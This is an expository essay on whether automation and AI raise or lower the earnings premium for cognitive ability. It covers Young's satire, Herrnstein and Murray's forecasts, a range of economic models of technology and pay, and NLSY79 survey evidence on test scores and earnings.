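# Automation, Cognitive Ability and Income: Whether New Technology Favours High-Intelligence Workers

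## The claim that technology rewards intelligence

People who do well on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and mathematics earn more, on average, than people who do badly. Since the late 1950s, several writers have argued that technology widens this gap. They say that as machines take over simple work and complicated work multiplies, employers pay more for people intelligent enough to do it, which increases income inequality. The American political scientist Charles Murray made this argument most directly in the 1990s and expected the trend to continue into the 21st century. Now that AI systems write text and computer code, other writers predict that intelligence will lose its market value, much as physical strength did when factories filled with machines.

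### From satire to forecast

The claim begins with a satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* by the British sociologist Michael Young (1958). Its narrator, a complacent scholar in the 2030s, looks back on a century in which Britain learned to sort its people by test score. He defines merit as intelligence plus effort, or I + E = M. In his account, early factory machinery helped people of low ability because someone still had to feed it and press its levers. But the simpler a job became, the more easily a machine could do all of it, so unskilled factory work disappeared, as did most book-keeping and typing jobs. By 1988 an official committee judged about a third of adults unemployable in the ordinary economy, and the government's remedy was to train them as servants for the clever.

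Pay also becomes far more unequal. At the fictional European Atomic Authority in 1992, a lift attendant gets £450 a year and the president £60,000. Young's narrator does not blame machines for that gap. It comes from the size of the organisation, which has 222 salary grades spaced about £250 apart. Automation in the book determines who loses work. Later writers tended to combine the two explanations.

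In *Down with meritocracy*, Young (2001) wrote that his book *The Rise of the Meritocracy* had been "a satire meant to be a warning" and complained that Tony Blair was using "meritocracy" as a compliment.

Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, made a similar prediction in earnest in "I.Q.", the lead article in the September 1971 issue of *The Atlantic*. Caploe's report for the student newspaper, *Herrnstein in 'The Atlantic' Predicts American Meritocracy*, sets out the reasoning. If people inherit differences in mental ability, if success requires those abilities, and if earnings and prestige depend on success, then social standing will depend to some extent on inherited differences. Technology enters the argument in one of the syllogism's five corollaries, which predicts that it will put some workers out of a job permanently because they lack the minimum IQ for the new jobs of a more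 complex society. A hostile reply, Science for the People's *Science in the Justification of Class Structure* (1972), quotes the bluntest version, in which technical progress could make unemployment hereditary "about as certainly as bad teeth" are now.

Colleagues quickly found weaknesses in Herrnstein's argument. His forecast needed a steady trend towards a more open society, but the sociologist Michael Useem told the newspaper that social mobility showed no such trend. Caploe complained that Herrnstein presented speculation about chronic technological unemployment as fact when researchers had barely begun to study it. Both objections seem right for 1971. An argument about pay doesn't need the claim about genes, because an employer who wants someone to untangle a difficult contract pays for the ability, whether it came from the worker's parents, school or luck.

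Herrnstein and Murray brought the argument to a mass readership with *The Bell Curve* (1994), whose first part is titled "The Emergence of a Cognitive Elite". The book is notorious for its claims about race, but the question of technology and pay does not depend on them.

In *Income Inequality and IQ*, a short monograph for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Murray (1998) summarised that first part in five points. Over the twentieth century, mostly in its second half, the most prestigious tier of education had shifted from selecting for social class to selecting for intelligence. A much larger proportion of people in the top tenth by IQ had entered occupations that demand a high IQ. IQ was one of the best single predictors of productivity at work. Its market value had increased during the last half of the century. All the technological and economic forces behind these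 developments "may be expected to continue into the next century".

Only the last two of these points concern the price of intelligence. Universities and professions can become much better at selecting clever people without anybody's pay changing, and IQ could have predicted productivity just as well in 1950 as in 2000. The monograph's earnings figures follow a single generation as it grows up, so they cannot be used to distinguish a rising price for ability from the way careers ordinarily diverge with age.

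Murray was also more careful about income than his reputation suggests. In *IQ and Economic Success* (The Public Interest, 1997), he described a society in which "the intellectually blessed become ever more rich and powerful". A year later he warned that IQ does not provide a simple explanation of income inequality. More than half a million American professors come almost entirely from the top tenth of the IQ distribution but earn only professors' salaries, while an entrepreneur of average IQ with a good idea can make millions. The most successful partner in a law firm is not necessarily the cleverest, and other qualities matter more in sales. Murray still maintained that modest correlations can have large social consequences and that IQ is "an indispensable piece of the puzzle". This is the claim worth testing, and individual examples of rich people with low IQs or poor people with high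 IQs do not refute it.

### Ability, education and skill

Years later, in a Claremont Review of Books review of two books on the new economy, Murray complained that countless writers had described the growing rewards for the smart but credited education and never mentioned cognitive ability. The complaint is fair, but much of the evidence people cite to show that intelligence is increasingly well paid is also about education.

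*Cognitive ability* here means what reasoning, verbal and mathematical tests measure, whatever its origin. Murray says IQ tests measure mental quickness, accuracy in processing complex information, and the ability to draw inferences and extrapolate. He excludes common sense and wisdom, and treats industriousness, charm, honesty, creativity and courage as separate traits. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115, and the top tenth begins at roughly 120. Most American research on pay uses the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the US military developed to screen recruits. Researchers can convert AFQT scores to the IQ scale.

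*Education* means years of schooling or the degrees a person holds. It is correlated with ability because people who score high on ability tests stay in school longer, and because schooling raises scores. How much it raises them is disputed. Murray, in the Claremont Review of Books, accepts that scores rise substantially when children who would otherwise have had no schooling get some, but argues that improving existing schools raises them very little.

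*Skill* is what a worker has learned to do, such as welding, drafting a will or writing in a particular programming language. It can lose its value in a year while the worker's ability stays the same. Tyler Cowen, an economist whose book *Average Is Over* Murray was reviewing, gives the example of freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers during the game. The champions are the people who best judge when to trust the computer and when to overrule it, rather than the strongest chess players. A labour market that worked this way would pay well for a skill. Whether it would pay for IQ depends on who acquires the skill, which is an empirical question.

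Skill, intelligence and education are easy to confuse. Reason's *Cracked Bell* (1995), a review of *The Bell Curve*, describes the authors' worry that "high-skill, high-IQ persons" are being separated from low-skill, low-IQ ones. High skill and high IQ usually occur together, but a rise in pay for skill is not necessarily a rise in pay for IQ. Similarly, the college premium, the pay gap between college graduates and workers with only secondary schooling, could grow because employers want more intelligent people, because they want what colleges teach, or because they have started asking for a degree.

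Science for the People, a collective of left-wing scientists, argued that intelligence tests capture the habits of mind of the upper and middle classes and leave out most of the mechanical, manual and social skills that working-class people need. Schools and employers then use these tests to decide who advances, so the group found a correlation between scores and success "hardly surprising". The second argument has some force, because where schools or employers select people by score, part of what looks like pay for ability is pay for having the score. It has less force for the AFQT scores that researchers use, because most of the young people in those surveys never showed their results to a civilian employer.

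### The opposite forecast

AI has given people a reason to predict the opposite of what Murray predicted. In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, the policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that when much of production was physical, strong people presumably produced more and so had more "merit" in the modern sense. Industrial machines took over much of that work, and strength lost value relative to other traits. Intelligence now brings the highest earnings, which Bruenig regards as an accident of current technology that people have mistaken for a moral order. AI already does, for a few dollars, coding tasks that used to earn programmers large sums. If that spreads across well-paid intellectual work, intelligence might become worth about as much as the ability to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head. Bruenig finds the prospect "quite thrilling" on egalitarian grounds, but admits that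 he does not know how far AI will go and that people may find another trait to rank each other by.

The history weakens Murray's forecast. If machines once lowered the pay for a valuable human trait, then the rise in pay for intelligence up to 1998 doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue to 2030. The history gives less support to Bruenig's prediction that pay for intelligence will fall. Mental arithmetic is an awkward example for Bruenig, because calculators made the skill worthless but most people who had been good at it found other well-paid uses for their intelligence. A machine that takes over one use of intelligence lowers the pay for intelligence in general only if the remaining uses are few or badly paid. Bruenig also expects curious people to use AI as a tutor and become smarter, while people who dislike learning let it do their thinking for them. That would widen the differences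 in people's abilities just as the market was paying less for those abilities.

Others have made similar arguments. An essay in UnHerd (2026) compares AI to spectacles, which gave nobody a hawk's vision but stopped bad eyesight from shutting people out of reading, driving or fine craftsmanship. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist David Autor (2024) argues that AI could extend expertise (a skill, in the terms above) to more workers. Even Cowen, who in *Average Is Over* predicted a "hyper-meritocracy" of people who work well with computers, warned in a later column that AI may cut the status and earnings of people who work with words. The column is quoted at length in *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

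The older view still has defenders. In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, Hedoin expects a minority to maintain or improve their reading and writing skills while these skills become rarer among everyone else, and thinks they may therefore become more valuable.

Whichever forecast turns out right, cheaper intelligence need not bring the more equal incomes Bruenig hopes for, because the money that clever employees no longer earn may not go to poorer people. The UnHerd essay notes that much of the gain from the most advanced AI may go to a small number of firms and their owners. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, argue that a forty-year arrangement in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the income from finance is ending. If they are right, inequality could grow even if highly paid employees lose ground.

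### Five claims in one

"Technology rewards intelligence" bundles together at least five statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Able people earn more than less able people.
2. The return to ability has risen. (The return is the percentage difference in pay that goes with one more SD of test score.)
3. New technology caused the rise.
4. The rise explains much of income inequality.
5. AI will continue it.

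The first statement on this list does not imply the last, though people readily move from one to the other. If employers had paid the same premium for ability for a hundred years, clever people would earn more, but there would be no rise to explain. The return to ability could also have risen because unions weakened or trade expanded, not because of technology. Skill-biased technical change, the economists' theory that new machines raise the demand for skilled workers relative to others, is one of several possible explanations. Bruenig accepts the first statement outright and hopes the last is false, and these positions are consistent.

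One good survey with test scores and wages can show whether more able people earn more. Showing that the return to ability has risen requires at least two surveys from different dates, with comparable tests and workers of similar age. Attributing the rise to technology is harder still, because much else changed in the decades when computers spread through workplaces.

Whether a higher return explains much of inequality is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic surprises people. Economists usually measure pay in logarithms, so that a given distance means the same percentage difference for a cleaner and a surgeon. Suppose that

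log pay = p × A + u

where A is ability in SDs from the average, p is the return, and u stands for everything else that affects pay. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a common measure of inequality. A has a variance of 1 by construction. If u is unrelated to A, then

variance of log pay = p² + variance of u

and ability contributes p squared.

In an invented example, the variance of log pay is 0.35 and the return to ability, p, is 0.15, so one more SD of ability goes with about 16% more pay. Ability then contributes 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance, or 6.4% of the total. If p rises by a third, to 0.20, which would be a dramatic change in any labour market, and everything else stays the same, ability's contribution grows to 0.04. Inequality, measured by the total variance, then rises by 0.0175, or 5%.

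The same change has a much larger effect on the pay gap between workers at opposite ends of the IQ scale. When p is 0.15, a worker with an IQ of 130 earns on average 82% more than one with an IQ of 70, four SDs lower. When p is 0.20, the gap is 123%. Murray's claim that a modest correlation has large consequences for some people is therefore compatible with a critic's claim that ability accounts for little of the overall spread in pay. Most people are nowhere near the ends of the scale, and workers with identical scores differ enormously in pay.

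If total variance had risen from 0.35 to 0.50 over the period, the extra 0.0175 from ability would account for about 12% of the increase, and other factors would have to explain the remaining 88%.

The analysis so far is unrealistic in assuming that ability is unrelated to the other things that raise pay, since able people tend to have richer parents and more schooling. Dropping that assumption adds a term to the variance, 2p times the covariance of A and u (a measure of how far the two move together), so a higher return raises inequality by more than the simple formula implies. With a covariance of 0.05, the rise in p from 0.15 to 0.20 adds 0.0225 to the variance instead of 0.0175. A researcher who leaves out family background will also tend to overstate p, because the estimate will include some of the effect of parents' money.

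## How technology could raise or lower the pay for ability

Economists have several conflicting theories of how technology changes the pay for ability. Most concern education, skill or know-how, so using them to make predictions about people who do well on tests takes an extra step.

### Supply and demand for skill

Start with an economy that has two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, who can partly replace each other. If competition pushes the pay of each kind towards what one more such worker adds to output, then

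log skill premium = (D − log relative supply) ÷ σ

The skill premium is skilled pay divided by unskilled pay. Relative supply is the number of skilled workers for each unskilled one, and D is an index of how strongly current production methods favour skilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. The less readily they swap, the further the skill premium has to fall before they hire a given number of extra skilled workers.

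Suppose σ is 1.6, demand for skill rises by 20 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm, each close to 1%), and relative supply rises by 10. The premium then rises by (20 − 10) ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 log points, or about 6.4%. If supply had risen by 30 log points instead, the premium would have fallen by 6.25 log points, even though technology favoured skilled workers just as strongly. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this as a race between education and technology.

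Skill-biased technical change is a rise in D, the relative demand for skilled workers. Researchers cannot observe D directly, so they infer it from pay and the supply of workers. If weaker unions or a lower minimum wage cut unskilled pay, this method can mistake the effect for technical change.

In practice "skilled" nearly always means "has a degree". A country can double its share of graduates in a generation, but it can't so easily double the share of people who would pass a fixed mark on a reasoning test, so supply may not keep up if employers want ability itself. With no extra supply, the same 20-point rise in demand lifts the premium by 12.5 points instead of 6.25. Murray's forecast is therefore strongest if employers want ability and schooling can't raise it. However, this calculation uses a value of σ from research on graduates, and nobody has shown that able and less able workers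 are as hard to substitute for each other as graduates and non-graduates.

### The advantage of learning quickly

The formula compares an economy before a change with the same economy after everyone has adjusted. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises most theories of technology and work for comparing only these two states, because workers who lose a job to a machine go through unemployment, mismatched skills and a slow search for other work. An older view is that ability is most valuable during this period of adjustment.

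Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that educated people take up new methods sooner. In their model, the best available technology improves at a steady rate g, and each year a worker closes a fraction f of the gap between current and best practice. The worker's productivity eventually settles at f ÷ (f + g) of the best.

In an invented example, a quick learner closes 20% of the gap between their own practice and best practice each year, and a slow learner closes 10%. If technology improves by 2% a year, the quick learner works at 91% of best practice and the slow learner at 83%, an advantage of 9% for the quick learner. If technology improves by 4% a year, the advantage grows to 17%. If technology stops improving, both eventually catch up and the advantage disappears, however sophisticated the technology has become.

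Theodore Schultz, who studied farming, broadened the idea in 1975. A farmer who hears of a new seed has to notice that it matters, judge whether it suits the land, and rearrange everything else around it. Schultz called this the ability to deal with disequilibria. Like Nelson and Phelps, Schultz was thinking mostly of schooling. Galor and Moav applied the idea to ability in *Ability-biased technological transition, wage inequality, and economic growth*. In their growth model, faster technical progress raises the return to ability. It also widens pay gaps both within and between the skilled and unskilled groups, and temporarily lowers the average pay of the unskilled. The prediction about gaps within groups is useful because a model with only two kinds of worker cannot explain why one graduate earns more than another.

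Murray's forecast depends on technology continuing to change, and the return to ability will keep rising only if that change speeds up. When a technology stays the same for twenty years, people write manuals, set up training courses and simplify the controls, and slower learners pick it up. Even if the advantage that each technology gives to abler workers is temporary, the next technology may arrive before the last one has settled, and a worker could spend a whole career in the transition.

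Hornstein, Krusell and Violante (2004) survey mechanisms through which new technology raises the returns to education, experience and "luck" as well as ability. Luck could include having joined a firm that bought the new machines early. They also stress that pay gaps widened in the United States, while Europe instead saw a sharp rise in unemployment. If the same shock caused both, working through different institutions, then a fall in demand for less able workers can lead to job losses, which a researcher who looks only at the pay of people in work will miss.

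### Which tasks the machine takes over

None of these models describes what a machine actually does. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane began there in 2003. Computers of the time followed explicit rules, so they could take over routine tasks such as posting figures to a ledger. They could not persuade a customer or diagnose an odd fault, and they couldn't clean a hotel room either. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, give the production function at the centre of that work:

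Y = (R + K)^α × N^(1−α)

Here Y is output, R is routine labour, K is computer capital and N is non-routine labour, while α sets the relative importance of routine work. Adding R to K makes routine workers and computers perfect substitutes, so routine workers can't be paid more than it would cost to replace them with computers. If α is one half and the price of computing halves, routine pay halves too. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour, which doubles non-routine pay.

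In this model, able people gain from computers if they do non-routine work, as many do, but intelligence itself earns no extra pay. A clever book-keeper doing routine work therefore loses out, while a hotel cleaner may not. Since routine work was common in middle-paid jobs, computers could raise the return to ability in the upper half of the labour market while narrowing the pay gap between the middle and the bottom.

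Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later turned this into a general account in which production consists of many tasks, and technology keeps changing which ones people do and which ones machines do. Automation pushes down the pay of workers whose tasks it takes over. It also makes production cheaper, so firms expand and hire for the remaining tasks, and new tasks appear that only people can do at first. Pay can rise or fall, depending on which of these effects is largest. In the computer era, the losses fell mainly on workers without degrees because of which tasks were automated, and automating different tasks could have hurt other workers instead.

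Clever workers who lose their tasks to automation can probably do a wider range of other jobs than less able workers can. When they move, they compete with the people already in those jobs and may lower pay there.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add that jobs bundle tasks together. An accounting clerk, for example, enters figures and also works out why they don't match. Suppose workers can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and must do all the tasks in their job that machines don't. If a machine removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, and pay falls.

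Computers took over a lot of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. This was the easier part of an accounting clerk's job but the harder part of an inventory clerk's, which left inventory clerks mostly counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018 accounting clerks' real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18 as their numbers fell by roughly a third, while inventory clerks' pay fell from about $14 to $12 and their numbers nearly tripled. If only the share of a job open to automation mattered, the two groups should have fared alike. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that firms may have needed no more accounts than the remaining clerks could produce.

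Autor and Thompson measure expertise by looking for uncommon, field-specific words in task descriptions, and the vocabulary of plumbing or masonry counts as much as that of engineering. Expertise in this sense is not the same as intelligence. Able people benefit from scarce expertise to the extent that they find it easier to acquire, and they lose that advantage when a machine makes the expertise unnecessary. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI can raise the barriers to some elite occupations while opening others.

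Two newer models examine how technology opens occupations to more workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe two opposing effects on pay in an occupation. Higher productivity raises pay, but pay falls as more people become able to do the work. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate a model in which AI can augment, automate or simplify tasks. In their model, pay inequality falls whether AI progress is slow or rapid, mainly because simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for jobs they couldn't do before. Less skilled workers also find AI harder to adopt, which makes the fall in inequality smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

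### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

In all these models, somebody who is slightly better at a job earns slightly more. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why this doesn't hold in some markets. If one person's work can reach every buyer at almost no extra cost, and buyers would rather have the best than more of the second best, most of the money goes to very few people.

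Suppose two programmers each write a program for filling in tax returns. One program saves a typical user $100 in tax and the other saves $99. Because copies cost nothing to make, competition drives the price of the worse program down to almost nothing, and the better one can sell for about $1. If the number of users grows from a thousand to ten million, the better program's earnings rise from $1,000 to $10 million while the other programmer still earns next to nothing, even though neither programmer's talent has changed.

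Recordings, broadcasting and software let one person's work reach many more people, which raises pay at the top but does nothing for most able people. The second-best tax program also took a clever person to write, but it may earn far less than the best one. In a market like this, pay depends more on a person's rank than on their ability score, and the average return to ability across the whole workforce might hardly change while a few incomes multiply.

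### What AI does for its user

Whether AI makes ability more or less valuable depends first on how the AI's work combines with the user's. Suppose one worker produces 100 units a day and another produces 50.

AI might add the same amount to both workers' output, say 50 units. They would then produce 150 and 100 instead of 100 and 50, so the abler worker's lead would shrink from 100% to 50%, though it would still be 50 units. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, build their model around a floor of this kind. They reason that a novice and an expert who make the same request of the same system get equally good drafts, so the expert has an advantage only in editing them. They cite a customer-support study in which AI help raised the weakest agents' results by 35% and left the strongest about where they were. An equal floor would have raised the strongest agents' results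 by the same number of units, so the finding looks more like the effect of a tool that helps only people who are worse than it is. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found that less educated people gained more from AI in absolute terms.

AI might instead multiply what each worker can do. If it raises everyone's output by half, two workers who produced 100 and 50 units now produce 150 and 75. The gap widens from 50 units to 75, but the abler worker still produces twice as much, so the return to ability, measured as a percentage, is unchanged. People who say that AI "amplifies" talent often overlook this. If the AI also adds even a small fixed amount to everyone's output, the percentage gap narrows.

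AI will raise the return to ability only if it helps able people by a larger percentage than others. It could do so where its output is worth little without good judgement. A system that lists twenty possible diagnoses is valuable to a doctor who can rule out the seventeen implausible ones, but may be dangerous in the hands of one who can't. Chen and Meng put differential diagnosis, complex legal strategy and the design of large software systems in this category. The freestyle chess players Cowen describes also belong there, since they had to know when to overrule the computer.

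AI can also replace its user. If it produces 120 units a day for less than either worker's wage, an employer has no reason to pay more for the worker who produces 100 than for the one who produces 50. Neither can earn more for this task than the AI costs, and ability keeps its value only in the other work that remains. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI substitutes more closely for cognitive labour than for manual labour, and at some point in its model cognitive workers start to want manual jobs. The fall in relative cognitive pay is an assumption of the model, so the paper is not evidence that it will happen.

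Jackson and Kanik sort workers by their role in relation to AI rather than by their level of skill. Engineers and researchers who build AI, and who could also work elsewhere, see their pay grow faster than the economy. Doctors, teachers and managers see theirs grow at the same rate as the economy. People who do routine coding, translation or legal clerking compete directly with AI, and their pay falls in absolute terms while AI is displacing them. During that transition, the ratio of the builders' pay to the displaced workers' pay depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many workers are in each group. This contradicts the supply-and-demand formula, in which training more AI engineers would narrow the gap. The classification can also put people of similar ability in different groups, since a good translator and a good machine-learning researcher may have had similar test scores at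 eighteen.

In Chen and Meng's model, when AI makes workers more alike, value moves to the owners of things AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power and distribution networks. Whether total inequality rises or falls depends on whether AI is proprietary or a cheap commodity, and on how much profit firms share with employees. Chen and Meng decline to say which outcome is more likely. They also offer an untested prediction that employers who can no longer judge applicants by their AI-assisted work will rely more on degrees. If they are right, the college premium could rise while the return to ability falls.

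### Why the effect can reverse as AI improves

An experiment's finding that today's AI narrows the gap between workers may be weak evidence about the effect of a better AI. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows why with a model of a single job made up of two tasks. In the simplest version, a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills in the two tasks. AI can do one of the tasks, and a worker hands that task over only if the AI is better at it.

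Suppose the more able worker has a skill of 4 in both tasks, the other worker has a skill of 1 in both, and AI becomes available for task one.

| AI's skill in task one | Abler worker's output | Other worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

At first only the weaker worker uses the AI, and the difference between the two workers shrinks. Once the AI is better than both of them, both use it, and they differ only on task two, where the abler worker is still four times as good. Each further improvement in the AI then widens the difference again.

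Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output. The ratio of outputs instead falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, so on these assumptions the percentage return to ability never recovers. It does recover if the two tasks are harder to substitute for each other. If output equals the harmonic mean of the two skills, so that weakness in one task lowers output more, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and then rises back towards 4 as the AI improves.

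All this assumes that the worker who is better at one task is also better at the other. If their strengths differ, AI can help the leading worker first by taking over that worker's weak task, which raises inequality from the start. People who are good at one cognitive skill tend to be good at others, which is why a single ability score is useful. Benzell and Myers find a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, among 1,618 people in a national survey. Earlier studies found correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7 between cognitive and social skills, and from about −0.4 to 0.1 between cognitive and manual skills.

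Skills that tend to go together in the whole population can be negatively related within one firm. Firms tend to employ people of similar overall quality, so an employee who is better with numbers than a colleague may well be worse with clients, since someone better at both would probably work elsewhere. An experiment on one firm's staff can therefore be a poor guide to how the same AI affects the whole population.

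If AI takes over both tasks and does them better than anyone, the difference in output between people disappears. Benzell and Myers warn against reading much into this result, because it occurs only when there is no work left that some people do better than others.

### AI as adviser and AI as colleague

The models so far treat jobs as fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) allow firms to reorganise around AI, and find that who gains depends on whether the AI can work by itself.

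In the model, problems vary in difficulty. Knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, and somebody with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of problems. Less knowledgeable people try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". Because a solver applies their knowledge to a whole team's unsolved problems, pay rises faster than knowledge, for much the same reason as in Rosen's markets. A solver who supports four workers gains four times as much from a little extra knowledge as a person working alone.

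Ide and Talamàs then add a large supply of AI agents that can do anything a person of a certain level can do. In one of their illustrations, the AI has knowledge of 0.425, meaning that an agent solves 42.5% of problems and fails at the other 57.5%. Helping with a problem takes half as much time as pursuing one from the start, so one human solver can support 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.575), or about 3.5 agents. The solver's pay is the number of agents multiplied by the difference between the solver's knowledge and the AI's. Someone who can solve everything therefore earns about 3.5 × 0.575, or 2, while a person who knows as much as the AI earns 0.425.

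People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose from its arrival. The most knowledgeable people always gain, provided helping others is easy enough and some problems still defeat the AI. The least knowledgeable lose if the AI is weak, because it competes with them for routine work and draws the best problem-solvers away from them. They gain if the AI is strong enough, because they can then get help easily. In that case both ends of the scale do well and the middle does badly, a pattern that a single figure for the return to ability would hide.

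If AI can only give advice, for technical or legal reasons, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most, because it solves problems for them and can't take their jobs. The most knowledgeable do less well than they would with autonomous AI, because an AI that only advises can't do their routine work and may compete with them as an adviser. Total output is also lower, which is a drawback of restricting AI's autonomy to protect equality.

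Clever people do worse in two extensions of the model. If AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people also lose. If computing power exceeds the work available, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The model also treats knowledge as fixed and ranks everyone on one scale, which is a large simplification for systems that are very good at some things and poor at others.

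*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) does not measure ability on a single scale. In its model, machines attempt each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to people, who waste time on those they can't solve either. Human work becomes more valuable when AI learns to solve problems that people can't, because people then waste less time, and less valuable when AI learns to solve problems that people already could. Everyone in the model has the same abilities, so it addresses the general level of pay, not the gap between more and less able workers.

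### How to tell the models apart

Supply and demand, fast learning and task displacement each explain a rising college premium about equally well, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long. Telling them apart takes more specific observations, most of which require data on test scores as well as pay.

| Model | Prediction for able workers | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
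| Supply and demand | Pay rises when demand for ability outruns supply | The premium falls after a surge in skilled workers, with no change in technology |
| Speed of adaptation | A large advantage during change, which fades afterwards | The return to ability peaks in newly changed occupations and shrinks as the technology ages |
| Task displacement | Gains or losses according to who did the automated task | Workers with equal scores diverge in pay according to their former tasks |
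| Expertise (Autor and Thompson) | Gains where machines remove easy tasks, losses where they remove hard ones | Pay and employment in an occupation move in opposite directions |
| Superstar markets | Enormous gains for a few and little for the rest | Pay pulls away only at the top, in markets where copying is cheap |
| AI as a floor | A smaller percentage advantage | All users gain the same number of units |
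| AI that needs judgement | A larger percentage advantage | Able users gain by a higher percentage than others |
| AI as replacement | A lower return in the tasks it takes over | Pay for the task follows the price of AI, whoever does it |
| Improving AI (Benzell and Myers) | A narrower gap at first, which may widen later | Repeated tests of the same workers with better AI show a reversal |
| AI in firms (Ide and Talamàs) | Smaller gains from advisory AI than from autonomous AI for the most knowledgeable | Top pay rises further where firms let AI work alone than where it only advises |

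## Test scores and earnings in American surveys

Most American research on test scores and pay relies on one survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth that began in 1979 (NLSY79). It has followed 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964, most of whom took the AFQT in 1980, when they were about 15 to 23. Researchers can compare these early scores with what the same people earned many years later. *The Bell Curve* used the survey to study poverty, crime and marriage, but did not examine how much of the variation in earnings was associated with IQ. Murray wrote the 1998 monograph partly to fill that gap.

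### Earnings by test score

Murray sorted respondents into five IQ bands and looked at their earnings in 1993, when they were 28 to 36.

| IQ | Share of population | Median earnings | Median family income | Average weeks worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and above | 10% | $36,000 | $55,700 | 45.4 |
| 110–119 | 15% | $27,000 | $48,470 | 45.2 |
| 90–109 | 50% | $21,000 | $40,200 | 41.8 |
| 80–89 | 15% | $13,000 | $29,830 | 36.5 |
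| Below 80 | 10% | $7,500 | $19,100 | 30.7 |

Median earnings in the top band were 4.8 times those in the bottom band. Some of that gap comes from how much people worked. Dividing median earnings by average weeks is crude, but it gives about $790 a week at the top and $240 at the bottom, which cuts the ratio to a little over three. For a claim about the market price of intelligence, pay per hour or week is the better measure, although it leaves out people whom no employer wanted at any wage. Family income differs less in proportion, by 2.9 to 1, because it includes spouses' earnings and welfare payments. (Wealth, which Jay Zagorsky later studied in the same survey, is a separate matter.)

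Across individuals, IQ and earnings had a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. IQ therefore predicted about 14% of the variance in earnings (0.37 squared).

High scorers might earn more because they had richer parents. Murray tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same, using IQ and an index of parents' income, education and occupation. Among 8,098 people, each extra IQ point was associated with $462 more a year at a given level of parental status, or about $6,900 for 15 points. One standard deviation of parental status was associated with $2,057 more a year at a given IQ. In comparable units, the coefficient for IQ was about three times as large as the one for parental status (0.31 against 0.10). Together, the two factors explained 14% of the variance in earnings, barely more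 than IQ alone.

### How a 30% premium can explain so little

Dickens, Schultze and Kane's *Does The Bell Curve Ring True?* (1995) analysed the same survey for the Brookings Institution three years before Murray's monograph. In their analysis, AFQT scores alone explained about 15% of the differences in hourly earnings, with similar results for annual earnings and family income. The figure fell to about 10% once they allowed for parents' education and occupation, number of siblings, where people grew up and ethnicity. They concluded that IQ was not nearly as decisive economically as Herrnstein and Murray had claimed.

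These numbers are almost the same as Murray's. The disagreement is over whether they are big, and an example from Dickens and colleagues shows why it is hard to settle. People with an IQ of 115 earn on average about 30% more than people with an IQ of 100. Yet 35% of people with an IQ of 115 earn less than the population average, while more than 40% earn at least 50% more than that average.

A simple model reproduces all three figures. In it, the natural logarithm of pay follows a bell curve with an SD of 0.68 among people with the same IQ. A 30% premium is 0.26 in logarithms, so the population average is 0.26 ÷ 0.68 = 0.39 SDs below the average for people with an IQ of 115, and 35% of them earn less than the population average. Pay 50% above the population average is about 0.2 SDs above their own average, and roughly 42% of them earn more than that. Ability adds 0.26² = 0.07 to the variance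 of log pay and everything else adds 0.68² = 0.46, so ability accounts for only 0.07 ÷ 0.53, or 13%, of the variance.

Dickens and colleagues also calculated what earnings would look like if everyone had the average AFQT score but still differed in every other way. The distribution hardly changed. They then did the reverse, giving each person only the earnings expected for their score, and thought the result looked very egalitarian. Both results seem to show that IQ makes little difference, but the second is less damaging to Murray than they suggest. Removing 15% of the variance cuts the SD of earnings by only 8%, because the SD is the square root of the variance. For the same reason, if only that 15% remained, the SD would be 39% as large as the real one, so earnings would be much less unequal than they are in America but still far from equal.

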